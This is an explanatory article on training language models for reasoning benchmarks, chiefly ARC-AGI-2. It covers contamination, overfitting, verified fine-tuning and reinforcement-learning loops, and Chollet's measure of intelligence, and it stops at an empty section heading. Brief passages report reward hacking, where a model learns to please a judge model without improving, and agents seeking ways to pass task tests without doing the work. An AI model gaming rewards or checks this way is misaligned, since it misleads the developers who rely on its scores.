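# Training aimed at a reasoning benchmark: how it speeds up the solution, and what the score then shows

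## What a reasoning benchmark is meant to measure, and what it means to train for one

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare AI systems. In a reasoning benchmark, a system should be able to work out the answers from the material it is given, without having seen them before. Developers publish a model's scores on such tests when they release it, and readers tend to take a high score as a sign that the model reasons well. But a developer can prepare a model, or the software around it, for a particular benchmark or its kind of question. Doing this on purpose is called targeting.

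ARC-AGI-2 is a collection of visual puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released in March 2025. The best results as of May 2025, listed in the paper *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), were no higher than 3 percent. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that before the end of that year the Foundation had verified a score of 54 percent for a commercial model with extra software around it. Preparation may account for much or little of that rise, and what one may conclude from the higher score depends on how much.

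Most systems tested on these benchmarks are large language models, programs that produce text piece by piece. Their output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a model, developers run it on many examples (the training set) and adjust the weights so that its output comes closer to those examples. Fine-tuning is a further, smaller round of training on material chosen for a particular purpose. Many recent models also write intermediate text, called a reasoning chain, before giving an answer, and developers can fine-tune a model on reasoning chains as well as on answers.

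A model that has practised on a question may answer it from memory. Researchers therefore score the model on a held-out test set, questions that they keep out of training, and treat the result as an estimate of how it would do on further questions of the same sort. If the test questions come from the same source as the training questions, the score estimates performance on questions from that source, and it doesn't by itself justify conclusions about questions from other sources.

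### An ARC task

ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019, and ARC-AGI-2 keeps its format. As Chollet and colleagues describe it, a task typically contains two to five demonstration pairs. Each pair shows an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver must infer the rule and produce the output for one or more new input grids. A grid measures at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours, which a language model usually receives as digits.

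In this invented task, which is far easier than the real ones, 0 stands for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green and 5 for grey.

```
First pair               Second pair              Test
input      output        input      output        input
2 0 0 0 0  2 0 0 0 0     3 0 0 0 0  3 0 0 0 0     1 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0  0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0  0 0 0 0 0     0 0 5 0 5
0 5 5 0 0  0 5 5 0 0     5 5 5 5 0  3 3 3 3 0     0 0 5 0 5
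0 0 0 0 0  0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0  0 0 0 0 0     0 0 5 0 0
0 5 5 5 0  0 2 2 2 0     0 0 5 5 0  0 0 5 5 0     0 0 5 0 0
```

In the first pair, the lower of two grey bars turns red, the colour of the corner cell. In the second pair, the upper bar changes, so the rule can't depend on which bar is lower. The longer bar changes in both pairs, so the rule seems to be to paint the longer bar in the colour of the corner cell. The bars in the test grid are upright, so neither is upper or lower, but one is still longer. The answer is the same grid with the four-cell bar in blue.

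According to *ARC AGI 2*, the documentation that comes with the data files, a solver must produce the correct output grid for every test input in a task, including working out the grid's dimensions. A nearly correct grid earns no partial credit. The rules allow two attempts at each test input, so a solver that is undecided between two readings of the task can submit an answer for each.

Real ARC-AGI-2 tasks combine several rules. In one, the solver has to crop the picture to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and place each in a hole of its own shape. The tasks require only elementary notions such as object, symmetry and number, not language or specialized knowledge of the world. Chollet and colleagues tested candidate tasks on 407 people and kept for evaluation only those that at least two of them could solve. Participants succeeded on 66 percent of the test inputs they attempted.

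### The public and the hidden sets

ARC-AGI-2 has four sets of tasks, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page lists as follows.

| Set | Tasks | Who can see it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | Anyone | Practice material for developers |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Anyone | Developers' own tests |
| Semi-private evaluation | 120 | The Foundation, and outside companies whose models it tests | Public leaderboard |
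| Private evaluation | 120 | The Foundation | Final ranking in the yearly competition |

The ARC-AGI-2 training set has 1,000 tasks, though sources disagree on the number. The documentation of the data files gives 1,000, a mixture of old and new tasks, and Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* page gives the same figure, out of a total of 1,360. The competition report gives 400, "imported from ARC-AGI-1". That number is probably left over from the earlier benchmark, since *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on the previous competition, records exactly 400 training tasks for ARC-AGI-1. The paper that introduced ARC-AGI-2 gives no number.

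The semi-private set exists because the Foundation must send the tasks to the company that runs a commercial model in order to test it. ARC Prize requires each company to agree not to keep the data, but acknowledges that some risk of a leak remains. Competition entries run on machines without internet access, so nobody outside the Foundation needs to see the private tasks.

In ARC-AGI-1, the public evaluation tasks were easier than the private ones, which made scores hard to compare. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers therefore matched the three evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point between them. A system's score on the public evaluation set should predict its score on the hidden ones, if nobody has tuned the system to the public tasks.

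### Skill and the acquisition of skill

The benchmark rests on a distinction that Chollet drew in 2019 between skill at a task and the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He proposed using the word "intelligence" only for the latter. A program may play Go better than any human yet be unable to learn another game, or need millions of rounds of practice to learn it. On Chollet's account, its skill at Go is little evidence of intelligence, because a developer can also supply skill. ARC Prize says that with unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge, developers can "buy" as much skill as they like.

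Chollet's definition therefore measures a system's skill relative to its priors (the knowledge its makers built in), its experience (the practice it has had) and the generalization difficulty of the tasks (roughly how far they lie from that practice). Suppose two systems with the same priors each solve 80 percent of a test, one after practice on a thousand tasks and the other after a million similar ones. They have the same skill, but the one that needed a thousand tasks is more intelligent by this definition, a difference that the score alone does not show.

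A task can be new to a system but familiar to the people who built it. The program that won the first ARC competition, in 2020, searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations and solved about 20 percent of the private tasks. The tasks were new to the program, but its author knew what ARC tasks are like and had chosen the operations to suit them. The author had therefore done some of the reasoning before the test began. For this reason, Chollet asks for developer-aware generalization, which is success on problems that neither the system nor its developers have seen or prepared for.

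No benchmark with a published format can fully satisfy this demand, since every developer can look the format up. The organizers can, however, decline to count systems that somebody has visibly prepared. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the successor benchmark, the ARC Prize Foundation promises to discount gains from direct targeting "to the extent possible", a necessary qualification because a laboratory's training data are not open to inspection.

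### Contamination and two kinds of overfitting

People who distrust a high score often say that the model "trained on the test". That phrase runs together several different things.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), on the open language model of the same name, checks for it by text matching and counts a training text as contaminated when it contains enough of a test item's wording. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) uses a broader definition that also includes paraphrases, translations and discussions derived from a test item. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses the term soft contamination for training items that text matching misses because they share a test item's content but not its wording.

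Contamination can be blatant. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave several models a few solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, continued with other questions from the same test, word for word, along with the official solutions and in one case a spelling mistake. Over many such runs, it reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems. Its score on that test fell from 100 to under 4 percent when it got no credit for problems it could recite. The model might have solved some of those problems without having seen them, so the lower figure is a minimum rather than a corrected score.

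Task-specific overfitting is a gain in score that comes from having seen the exact tasks used for scoring. The usual cause is contamination, but the gain can also arise without any training if someone who has studied the test tasks writes the harness, the software around a model that sets its prompts, memory, tools and number of attempts. To demonstrate this, the Foundation released a harness that scores 100 percent on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3 by replaying human players' moves.

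Domain-specific overfitting does not require exposure to the test tasks. The developer prepares the system for the whole task family, meaning all tasks that share the benchmark's format and kinds of rule, including tasks that nobody has written yet. The developer can do this by training on large numbers of synthetic lookalikes or by building strategies for that format into the harness. This improves performance on new tasks in the family but not on other kinds of task. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) illustrates how this changes what a test measures. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems of one type may have to reason through the fourth, whereas a model that has seen ten thousand can treat the next one as a familiar pattern.

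Whether training on ARC tasks counts as overfitting depends on what conclusion one wants to draw from the score. In the ordinary sense, an overfit model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh ones. A model that solves fresh ARC tasks after practising on others is not overfit in this sense, and its score is a sound measure of skill at ARC tasks. But the benchmark's designers intended the score to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, and it is a less reliable measure of that when the model has practised on similar tasks.

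### What a secret test set can and cannot stop

Suppose the task with the two grey bars belongs to the private set. Keeping it secret prevents contamination, because no laboratory can have the task in its training data. It also prevents task-specific overfitting, because no engineer can look up the answer and write "paint the longer bar in the colour of the corner cell" into a harness.

Suppose a laboratory makes no attempt to find out what the private tasks are. Its engineers study the public ones and notice that many involve comparing sizes, and that in many others one cell determines the colour of something else. They have a model generate and solve a hundred thousand new tasks along these lines, then train it on the solutions that pass a check. In some of these tasks the tallest column takes the colour of the frame, and in others the smallest square takes the colour of a corner cell.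 When the secret task comes up, the model has never seen it, but it has been trained on every ingredient thousands of times and only has to combine two of them. Keeping the private set secret made no difference, because the laboratory did not need to see it to train for it.

A system that has memorized public tasks does well on those and badly on hidden ones, and the gap reveals the memorization. Practice on the whole family of tasks raises both scores together, so this warning sign would not appear. The evaluation sets are carefully matched to make scores comparable, but the more closely the public tasks represent the private ones, the more useful they are as a pattern for practice material. Chollet and colleagues concede in their competition report that a hidden set does not protect against such practice when it resembles the public tasks too closely. The Foundation believes that commercial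 models have gained from such practice on ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally".

Keeping the test tasks secret doesn't fully prevent even the simpler problems, and it becomes less effective as the tasks are reused. The organizers of the ARC-AGI-1 competitions used the same 100 private tasks from 2020 to 2024 and returned an estimated 10,000 scores to participants. No participant saw the tasks, but each score gave a little information about which changes to a program helped, so over thousands of entries the programs could become fitted to those particular 100 tasks.

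Two questions remain. Does training aimed at a reasoning benchmark make scores rise faster than they otherwise would? And does a score gained this way show general reasoning, the ability to handle problems nobody prepared the system for? A yes to the first does not settle the second, because practice on one family of puzzles might raise the score on that family alone, or might also make a model better at reasoning about other things.

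## How the loop of generating, solving, checking and training works

*ARC-AGI-3* outlines a simple, mostly automated way to train a model on a whole family of puzzles. A developer asks a model for more tasks of the same kind, has them solved, checks the solutions with a reliable verifier (a program or model that decides whether an answer is right), trains on the reasoning chains, and repeats. According to the Foundation, the procedure can scale to millions of tasks, which would cover the family so densely that a model would have little left to work out when given a new task.

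Written out in full, the verified fine-tuning loop has four steps.

```
Given: a model M0 and some real tasks to serve as patterns
For each round t = 1, 2, 3, ...
  1. Generate  make new tasks; discard duplicates, faulty tasks, trivial tasks
  2. Solve     let the current model attempt each task N times,
               writing a reasoning chain and an answer each time
  3. Check     keep the chains whose answers pass the verifier,
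               at most K per task
  4. Train     adjust the weights on the kept chains to get model Mt
Stop when the score on tasks held out of training no longer rises
```

A model can improve by training on text that it wrote itself because a verifier picks out the correct attempts. A model that solves a task once in twenty attempts usually cannot identify which attempt succeeded, but a program that compares each answer with the correct grid can. Training on the chain from the successful attempt makes the model more likely to produce similar chains.

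### Making new tasks

A generator is a program that produces random examples of a task. For the task with the two grey bars, it would pick a corner colour, two different lengths and two positions, and draw the input grid. It would then draw the output grid with the longer bar in the corner colour. Because the program applies the rule, every example comes with its answer.

Writing generators by hand is slow. RE-ARC, a hand-written collection, has one generator for each of the 400 training tasks in ARC-AGI-1. Nguyen and Trinh point out in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) that it therefore gives unlimited new examples of 400 known rules but no new rules.

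Altering existing tasks takes less work. A developer can rotate or mirror every grid in a task, or swap the colours throughout. Eight orientations and about 3.6 million ways to reassign ten colours yield up to 29 million versions of one task, though all of them have the same underlying rule. In programming, alteration can produce problems that differ in substance. For example, the pipeline in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) inserts bugs into working code and writes a description of each one.

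Developers can also have a language model write the generators. For *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026), a coding agent wrote one for each of the 609 ARC-AGI-2 training tasks that RE-ARC did not cover. A model can invent new rules as well. In *ReSyn* (2026), a model reads one problem from each part of two reasoning benchmarks, Big-Bench Hard and KOR-Bench, and proposes keywords. For each keyword, it makes up a related task and writes the code. Taking topics from benchmarks could make the training more similar to those benchmarks, even if nobody set out to raise a particular score.

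A generator's raw output contains many duplicates. Nguyen and Trinh built their own rules from a small programming language and ran 89,600 candidates on a fixed set of probe inputs. Of these, 39 percent duplicated the behaviour of another rule, most of them after a rotation or reflection of the grids. Comparing the text of the programs would not have caught these duplicates, because no two candidates had the same code.

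The loop also has to filter for difficulty. According to *AutoGym* (2026), models of the same class can generally solve the tasks that a model writes in a single pass, so a model learns little from them. Nguyen and Trinh tried twelve shortcut programs on each task, including one that copies the input, and rejected any task that one of them solved. The same shortcuts solved 15.7 percent of the tasks from one of their earlier generators. *ReSyn* gives each generator a difficulty setting and keeps only generators for which the model's success rate falls as the setting rises.

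### Solving the tasks and checking the answers

A language model picks each next piece of text, or token, at random according to probabilities it computes. Its attempts at the same task therefore differ, so a developer can collect many and keep the good ones. Nguyen and Trinh ran the open model Qwen3.8-27B on the 1,076 test inputs of the ARC-AGI-2 training set, mostly twice each, with up to 48,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt. The model solved 959 of the inputs. They then removed chains of reasoning that repeated themselves or contained phrases such as "best guess", and kept the shortest remaining chain for each training input.

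The easiest way to check an answer is to compare it with the one the generator supplied, but this fails if the generator contains a mistake. Human reviewers corrected 19 of the 609 tasks in *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*. A second audit, using a model from another company, flagged 22 more possible errors. Seven were real faults in the synthetic data, nine were errors in the official ARC examples, and six were false alarms. One safeguard is to write a separate program that solves the task and compare its output with the generator's. *PotARCin* (2026) tests such programs on the original examples and on hundreds of generated ones.

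Even a generator that works correctly can produce an unfair task. If the example pairs fit two rules, a solver that finds the unintended one may give a reasonable answer and still fail the check. Nguyen and Trinh therefore accept a task only if its pairs rule out up to eight of the most similar rules in their collection and every rule that differs from the intended one at a single point in its code. They do not claim to exclude every other rule a person might think of.

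Sometimes nobody has the answer to the test input, for instance when a model has made up the puzzle but no program for it. The developer can then ask the model to write its rule as a program and check that the program reproduces the example pairs. Such a program can still fail on the test input. In the task with the grey bars, a program that looks for the longest horizontal run of grey cells reproduces both examples. But the bars in the test grid are upright, so every horizontal run is one cell long and the program has no longest run to paint.

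A majority vote can check answers without an answer key or a program. The developer samples many attempts and treats the most common answer as correct. Suppose a model solves a task in 3 of 64 attempts. If the 61 wrong answers are all different, the vote picks the right one. But if ten attempts give the same wrong answer because they share a misreading, the vote picks that answer, and training then makes the misreading more common.

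A verifier does more damage by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one, because the model trains on the wrong answer. When the verifier rejects a right answer, the developer loses an example but can sample another.

### Fine-tuning on the chains that pass

The simplest way to use the kept chains is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write them. Let x be a task, y the text of a kept chain with its answer, and yₜ the token at position t. For a model with weights θ, pθ is the probability that it gives to a token or a text. Training then minimizes

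```
L(θ) = − average over kept pairs (x, y) of  Σₜ log pθ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)
```

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied this loop to a model with 6 billion weights. The researchers started with a large set of questions and answers but only about ten worked solutions. The model imitated these solutions to write reasoning chains for the other questions. The researchers kept the chains that ended in the right answer and fine-tuned the original model on them. The fine-tuned model then wrote the next batch. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model trained this way scored 72.5 percent, 12.5 points more than the same model trained on answers alone.

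For questions the model got wrong, Zelikman and colleagues added a step they call rationalization. They showed the model the right answer, asked for a chain of reasoning leading to it, and trained on that chain as if the model had never seen the answer.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, dropped the hints and sampled more solutions. Their method, ReST-EM, sampled 32 solutions for each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 64 for each of 2,342 programming problems. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem. Without this limit, a programming problem that the model solves 80 percent of the time would contribute about 51 solutions, and easy problems would dominate the training data. Fine-tuning on the model's solutions worked better than fine-tuning on human-written ones, even when each set had only one solution per problem.

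Singh and colleagues also justify repeating the process by deriving it from expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method that alternates between weighting possible explanations and refitting a model to them. In its ideal form, no round can reduce a bound on the probability of answering the training problems correctly. This guarantee does not extend to new problems. On the programming set, results on the training problems kept improving in the second round while the test score fell, which they attribute to overfitting on a small set.

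### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to raise a numerical reward for what it produces. If a rule-based check sets the reward, such as a match with a known answer or a run of test cases, the method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. With r(x, y) equal to 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for one that fails, training maximizes the expected reward:

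```
J(θ)  = average over tasks x of  E[ r(x, y) ],      y drawn from pθ(· | x)

∇J(θ) = average over tasks x of  E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log pθ(y | x) ]
```

The second line is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the reward fastest. Wrong attempts have r = 0 and contribute nothing, which leaves the same expression as for fine-tuning on the kept chains. Zelikman and colleagues therefore describe their method as an approximation to reinforcement learning. In the fine-tuning loop, however, a fixed model generates a whole batch of chains before training begins, whereas in reinforcement learning the model is updated after every small batch and then generates the next one.

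The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method widely known with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It had its model write 16 attempts at each question and gave every attempt a score relative to the others, called its advantage:

```
Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁ … r₁₆) / (standard deviation of r₁ … r₁₆)
```

If the reward counts only correctness and one attempt in 16 is right, that attempt gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each wrong one gets −0.26. Training makes the tokens of the right attempt more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. A rare success therefore has a large effect, and each failure has a smaller one. The full objective limits how far a single update can shift the probabilities and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

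DeepSeek applied this to a base model that had not been fine-tuned on worked solutions. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Over that training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The training questions included 26,000 in mathematics, some from competitions, so the model had practised the kind of question on which it improved. The training set also contained artificial logic puzzles.

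That model, R1-Zero, wrote reasoning chains that were hard to read and mixed languages. For the released model, DeepSeek combined reinforcement learning with the older method. Partway through training, it sampled solutions, discarded the bad ones and fine-tuned on the rest. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that this fine-tuning set had about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others.

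### Laboratories that generate their own tasks

STaR and ReST-EM used fixed sets of existing problems, and DeepSeek-R1 relied mostly on collected ones. By the end of 2025, laboratories were describing ways to generate new tasks in bulk. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports 1,827 synthetic environments whose tasks are "hard to solve but easy to verify". *GLM-5* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses a set of real tasks to create thousands of new ones for an agent that operates a computer through text commands.

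The account in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) goes further, because there the company also trained the model to make tasks. It treats each task as a problem, an environment to work in and a system for checking the result. The model earned rewards for tasks that were difficult and free of serious flaws. For programming tasks, the work passes through several AI agents:

1. One agent chooses a starting point in a software project, designs a job to be done there and lists what a correct result must satisfy.
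2. Another sets up the files and tests and removes anything that gives the solution away.
3. Several different agents attempt the task.
4. An inspecting agent reads their attempts and looks for errors, mismatches between the description and the tests, and ways to pass without doing the work.
5. If it finds any, a repairing agent fixes them, adjusts tests that are too easy or too hard, and sends the task back for another check.

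DeepSeek states that it used no new training algorithm for this model and that better synthetic tasks and environments "account for essentially all of the observed gains". This is the company's assessment of its own product, but it fits the amount of machinery it built. The tasks involve programming and the use of software tools, not coloured grids. Grid puzzles would be much easier to produce, since they need no software project and can be checked by comparing two grids. Such laboratories could therefore have trained models on ARC tasks at scale, but this doesn't show whether any of them did.

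### Two rounds in numbers

Suppose a developer has 1,000 tasks that the model solves in 5 percent of attempts and 1,000 harder tasks that it solves in 0.1 percent. The model makes 64 independent attempts at each task. For an easier task, the chance that all 64 fail is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4 percent, so the developer gets at least one right chain for about 96 percent of these tasks. For a harder task, the chance is 0.999⁶⁴, or about 94 percent, so only about 6 percent of these tasks yield a right chain.

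A slightly unreliable verifier might pass every right answer but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. The 64,000 attempts at the easier tasks contain 3,200 right answers and 60,800 wrong ones. The verifier passes 608 of the wrong ones, so about 84 percent of the kept chains are right. The harder tasks yield 64 right answers and 639 wrong ones that pass, so only 9 percent of the kept chains are right. If the success rate is p and the verifier passes a fraction e of wrong answers, the share of kept chains that are right is p / (p + (1 − p)e).

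| Success per attempt | Tasks with a right chain after 64 attempts | Kept chains that are right if 1% of wrong answers pass | Kept chains that are right if 0.1% of wrong answers pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 84% | 98% |
| 1% | 47% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 9% | 50% |

When the verifier's error rate equals the model's success rate, about half the kept chains are wrong. A check that is good enough for easy tasks can therefore be useless for hard ones, which are the ones the developer most wants to learn from. Checking for an exact match with a correct grid avoids most of this problem.

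With a perfect verifier, the first round produces correct chains for about 962 of the easier tasks and 62 of the harder ones. Suppose that training on them raises the model's success rate on the harder tasks from 0.1 to 1 percent. Another 64 attempts per task then produce a correct chain for 474 of the harder tasks. If a second round of training raises the rate to 5 percent, the third round produces correct chains for 962 of them. Without any training, the developer would need about 3,300 attempts per task to match that result.

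The calculation assumes the rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. Whether it happens depends on how much the harder tasks have in common with the ones the model can already solve. Addition is a favourable case because long sums repeat the steps of short ones. Zelikman and colleagues started with a model that got under 1 percent of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. After 16 rounds, it answered 89.5 percent of sums with one to five digits correctly, compared with 76.3 percent for training on answers without chains.

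On competition mathematics, Singh and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from repetition. To test whether repeated rounds help only by adding data, they collected three times as many solutions from the original model and trained once. The resulting model scored 40.3 percent, compared with 41 percent after two normal rounds and 41.9 percent after three. The method improved the model at every level of difficulty, but most on problems it had already solved 25 to 75 percent of the time.

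### Where the loop stalls

If the model never solves a task, no chain passes the check, so the task provides no data for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because when all 16 attempts fail, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Some developers discard such tasks. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that DAPO, a later training algorithm, does this. Others sample more attempts or generate easier tasks as intermediate steps. Hints of the kind used in *STaR* help the model produce a chain but can lower the chain's quality. In preliminary trials by Singh and colleagues, such hints led to many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

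Generated tasks can also be too much alike. Nguyen and Trinh trained a small model on 36,000 tasks from just 72 short programs, together with 1,090 real tasks. This model writes answer grids directly, without reasoning chains, but it depends on variety in the same way. On new tasks from the same 72 programs, its accuracy rose from 5.8 to 61.7 percent. On 47 test inputs from real ARC-AGI-2 tasks, it solved nine before the training and eight after. In such a case, a developer who looks only at freshly generated tasks will see steady progress, so the stopping rule has to use tasks from another source.

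A right answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. In the task with the grey bars, a model might use the rule "paint every bar of three cells or more". That rule fits both examples and gives the correct test grid, though it would fail on a grid with bars of three and four cells. The verifier checks only the answer, so it passes the chain. Flawed chains pass more often on multiple-choice questions, because a guess among five options is right one time in five. If a model reasons correctly in 5 percent of attempts and guesses in the rest, only about 21 percent of the chains that pass contain correct reasoning.

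A whole grid is hard to guess, so a right answer to an ARC task is less likely to be pure luck. Nguyen and Trinh had an AI agent read all 1,144 chains they had kept by then, and it removed 16 for contradictions, loss of focus or similar faults. That is a low rate, but the chains had already passed several filters, most belonged to training tasks the model found easy, and an AI reader may miss errors. For a later training set, they also dropped right answers that looked like lucky guesses.

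Many fields lack a quick, automatic way to check answers. *DeepSeek-R1* leaves mathematical proofs out of its training questions because their correctness is hard to determine, and keeps only problems with a final answer that can be compared with a reference. For writing and general helpfulness, DeepSeek used a second model as the judge. The model in training can learn to get high scores from such a judge without getting better at the task, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek saw signs of this and used the judge's scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

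*ARC-AGI-3* gives two conditions under which current reasoning models can automate a field: the underlying model must know enough about the field, and there must be an exact measure of correctness. Meeting these conditions is often expensive, but not for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, because the tasks require little knowledge, the public sets show what they look like, and a computer can check an answer by comparing two grids cell by cell.

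## Theory: why dense practice raises a score, and what the score is then evidence for

A developer who runs the verified fine-tuning loop long enough will have trained the model on a close match for almost every task the test could contain. How long that takes depends on how many rules the task family has and whether the model can handle combinations of rules it never practised.

### How many tasks it takes to cover a family

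Suppose a family has M rules, all equally likely, and each task uses one of them. A developer generates N tasks at random. One task misses a particular rule with probability 1 − 1/M, so all N tasks miss it with probability (1 − 1/M)^N. The expected share of rules that turn up at least once is therefore:

```
share seen = 1 − (1 − 1/M)^N   ≈   1 − e^(−N/M)
```

With 1,000 rules, 3,000 tasks (three per rule) cover 95 percent of the rules. A test task from the same family then has a 95 percent chance of using a rule that the model has practised, even if nobody at the laboratory has seen the test. The approximation on the right shows that coverage depends on the number of tasks per rule, and five per rule raise it above 99 percent.

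Coverage takes far more practice when tasks combine rules, as those in ARC-AGI-2 do. If each task applies one of the 1,000 rules and then a second one, there are a million ordered pairs.

| Each task applies | Possible combinations | Seen after 3,000 tasks | Seen after 3 million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 1,000 | 95% | Practically all |
| Two rules in order | 1 million | 0.3% | 95% |
| Three rules in order | 1 billion | 0.0003% | 0.3% |

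A loop that produces millions of tasks, the scale the ARC Prize Foundation has in mind, could cover the pairs but not the triples. Only a model that learns each pair separately needs the 3 million tasks. A model that learns the rules one by one and can combine them might need only 3,000 two-rule tasks. Those tasks give 6,000 chances for a rule to appear, enough to show more than 99 percent of the single rules.

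The calculation assumes that all rules are equally likely, but real generators produce some more often than others. Suppose 99 percent of the generated tasks use 900 common rules and 1 percent use 100 rare ones. Then 3,000 tasks cover 96 percent of the common rules but only 26 percent of the rare ones, and the model would be largely unprepared for a test made up mostly of rare rules.

It also assumes that the practice tasks and the test tasks draw on the same rules. If a fifth of the test tasks use rules that the generator cannot produce, coverage stays below 80 percent however many tasks the developer adds. This mismatch may be why the small model that Nguyen and Trinh trained on 72 programs made no progress on real tasks. Benchmark designers can create the same mismatch on purpose by making the private tasks unlike the public ones.

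A model may need more than one example to learn a rule. If it needs three, 3,000 tasks give it enough practice on only 58 percent of 1,000 rules, and reaching 95 percent takes about 6,300 tasks.

Nobody knows M for ARC. Chollet deliberately did not formally define the family, so that it includes anything one can express in pairs of grids using only elementary notions. The formula shows how coverage grows with practice, but without M no one can use it to calculate what share of ARC a particular laboratory has covered.

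### Skill without generalization

Practice can help even when the practice tasks do not exactly match the real ones. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the example of a lookup table that stores each training situation with the right response. Given a new situation, the table returns the response stored for the most similar one. It generalizes only over a short, fixed distance. More data leave that distance unchanged but fill in the gaps between stored situations, until every new situation is close enough to a stored one. Chollet concludes that even this crude system can "solve" any task for which a developer can generate unlimited training data, such as a video game.

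He had in mind OpenAI Five, a program that had recently beaten top human players of the video game Dota 2 after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

We tend to treat a high score as a sign of intelligence because of our experience with people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and Chollet argues that this suggests they can learn other things too. The inference fails for a machine whose makers supplied the skill in another way. In the 1970s, many researchers expected that a program would need general reasoning ability to play chess at the highest level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without it, and its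 methods were of little use outside similar board games.

### Chollet's formal measure

Chollet turned this argument into a formula using algorithmic complexity, which measures the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that produces it. H(s) is that length for a string s, and H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that produces s given r as input. If r already contains most of s, H(s | r) is small. Programs are also strings, so the same method can measure how much of one program is already present in another.

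For a given task, let S be the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill θ on the test. Let C be the practice material and S_C the shortest program that does as well as possible on it. A₀ is the system before practice, Aₜ the system at step t of practice, and dₜ the data it receives at that step. In slightly simplified notation, Chollet's definitions are:

```
Priors                      P  = [ H(S) − H(S | A₀) ] / H(S)
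Experience                  E  = Σₜ [ H(S | Aₜ) − H(S | Aₜ, dₜ) ] / H(S)
Generalization difficulty   GD = H(S | S_C, A₀) / H(S)

Intelligence = average over tasks of  ω · θ · Σ_C Pr(C) · GD / (P + E)
```

Priors are the share of the solution the system contains before practice begins. Knowledge unrelated to the task does not count. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during practice. An example that repeats what the system has already absorbed adds nothing, but if a slow learner needs the same lesson ten times, all ten count as experience.

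Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution still missing once one has the starting system and the simplest program that succeeds during practice. In the task with the grey bars, the missing part is the changes that the program looking for horizontal runs would need to handle vertical bars. If the simplest program also passes the test, the difficulty is zero.

The remaining symbols are weights. ω is the value the evaluator places on the task, and Pr(C) is the probability of each course of practice that brings the system to the required skill.

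It follows from these definitions that a developer can raise skill while intelligence falls. Let p be the share of the solution that the system contains at the start, so that P = p and the missing share is 1 − p. Adding S_C to the input cannot make the missing part longer, apart from a negligible constant, so GD is at most 1 − p. Experience cannot be negative. The fraction in the formula therefore has an upper limit:

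```
GD / (P + E)  ≤  (1 − p) / p
```

The limit is 1 when the system starts with half the solution, 0.11 when it starts with 90 percent, and 0.01 when it starts with 99 percent. The skill level θ can be the same in all three cases.

Practice on generated ARC puzzles lowers the intelligence that the formula assigns to a system, whether the practice counts as priors or as experience. Chollet treats a single ARC puzzle as a task, so training on similar puzzles happens before the system meets the task and counts towards priors, which raises p. If the whole ARC family is the task instead, the same training counts as experience. When the practice puzzles cover the family densely, the simplest program that solves them all will also solve most of the test, so the generalization difficulty approaches zero.

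The formula cannot be calculated for any real model, because no general procedure computes H and laboratories do not disclose what A₀ contains. Chollet considers it impractical to measure prior knowledge in full and recommends comparing systems with similar priors. He also notes that ARC does not measure the generalization difficulty of its tasks, and that nobody had yet shown that a high score predicts success at anything else. He acknowledges that the definition itself is one choice among several.

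### An objection made before the scores rose

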